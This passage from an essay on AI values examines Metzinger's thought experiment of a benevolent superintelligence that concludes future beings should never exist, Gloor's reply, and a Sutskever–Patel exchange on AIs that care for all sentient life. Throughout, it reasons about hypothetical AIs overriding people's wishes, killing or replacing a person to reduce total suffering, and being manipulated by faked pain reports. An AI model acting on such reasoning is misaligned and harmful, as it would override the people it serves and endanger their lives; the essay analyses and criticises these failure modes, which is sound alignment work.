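Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that its designers have made altruistic. It respects human values and understands them better than humans do. It finds that conscious creatures suffer far more often than they realise, and that their lives almost never contain enough happiness to make up for the suffering. It also notices that people consider helping someone who is suffering more urgent than making a contented person happier, and infers that they value reducing suffering above increasing happiness.

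The AI then reasons that nobody can suffer from not existing, so it would be best for future conscious beings on Earth never to exist. It expects humans to disagree because evolution has given them an "existence bias", which makes them try to stay alive even when that isn't in their interest.

Metzinger, a philosopher, offers this as a thought experiment and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He acknowledges that the premise about how much creatures suffer might be false, or that people might reduce their own suffering enough to make it false for themselves through meditation, drugs or brain technology, perhaps with the AI's help. He doubts that even a superintelligence could do the same for all wild animals.

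Anti-natalism is the view that bringing new beings into existence is bad. Metzinger notes that its supporters generally don't call for killing those who already exist, and *Better never to kill?* reports that most forms of the view reject ending lives to end suffering. Metzinger's AI might only try to persuade people to stop having children. But if it aimed simply to minimise suffering, it would have a reason to kill people whenever that would prevent more suffering than persuasion, and only some other value, such as respect for people's rights, would stop it.

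In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor objects that the AI considers only how good or bad lives feel and ignores people's goals and what gives their lives meaning. A rock climber may accept fear and aching muscles because she wants to climb. Adding up her unpleasant moments doesn't show that she would be better off not climbing, let alone not living.

Gloor also argues that the AI's conclusion depends on how its designers told it to do ethics. If it inferred people's values from their choices, it could never conclude that their wish to go on living was a bias. If it worked out what they would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it would have many ways to resolve their conflicting desires, and greater intelligence wouldn't determine which was right. Gloor thinks people might accept a disturbing conclusion if the AI could persuade them by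 argument, without trickery, that it followed from their own values. If it couldn't, they would have to decide whether to trust its instructions or their own judgement.

### Whose suffering would count

Sutskever recommended building an AI that cares about sentient life. Patel replied that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs. He expected trillions of them, and later quadrillions, so humans would be a tiny minority. He wasn't sure that caring about sentient life was the right goal to give an AI if people wanted to keep some control over the future.

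Suppose there were 8 billion people and 8 trillion sentient AIs. An AI that counted everyone's pain equally would impose 1,000 units of pain on every person if this spared each AI slightly more than one unit. People also wouldn't know whether the AIs' reports of pain were true, and anyone who could fake suffering convincingly might be able to manipulate a caring superintelligence. Byrnes points out that people already use real or pretended emotions to manipulate those who care about them.

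Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He still thought it had merit, and wanted companies to have a short list of ideas to consider when building such systems. He also thought capping the power of the most powerful superintelligence would help, though he wasn't sure how to do this.

Later in the interview he described a danger in his proposal. If a sufficiently powerful system pursued something sensible, such as care for sentient life, "in a very single-minded way", people might not like the results. He suggested the answer might be not to build an agent that relentlessly pursues one reward. Humans, by contrast, tire of one reward and turn to another, and governments divide power among branches that restrain one another. He still thought things could go well for quite some time if the first few very powerful systems cared about sentient life. But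 when he described what companies should aim for, he also mentioned care for people and democracy, possibly in combination.

### What else the AI would have to value

To protect the cook's life, an AI would have to value his staying alive for some reason other than the pleasure and pain in his life. Suppose it counts both pleasure and pain, and subtracts L points for killing him. Treating his burn then beats replacing him only if 1,000 − L is less than 45, so L must be greater than 955. If the AI could make a being with 10,000 units of bliss, L would have to be greater than 9,955. A large enough gain from replacing him would outweigh any fixed penalty. A rule against killing him without his consent would avoid this problem if the AI treated it as a limit on its plans rather than another number to add up.

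The AI would also have to give weight to the cook's choices, including a choice to put up with pain. He might refuse a painkiller because it makes him drowsy, or keep a stressful job because he loves cooking. Valid consent would have to come from the cook as he is now, without deception, not from a happier version of him that the AI had already created.

An AI's respect for people's choices also needs limits. Jane, the diner in the 2013 thread, wanted a hamburger, and Pearce objected that she had ignored the cow. An AI that never interfered with Jane's choices would leave the cow unprotected, but always putting the cow's suffering first might lead it to take away far more than her hamburger. Its designers would have to decide which harms to others justify overriding a person's wishes, and how far the AI may go to prevent them.

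A complete model of the cook would contain his wish to live and everything he would refuse, but an AI moved only by pain would use this information only to predict him. An AI that satisfied Hare's principle would acquire his wish for cold water and also his wish to live, but it would still have to weigh his wish to live against everyone else's wishes. If trillions of AIs each slightly preferred to use his atoms for something else, their combined preferences could outweigh it.
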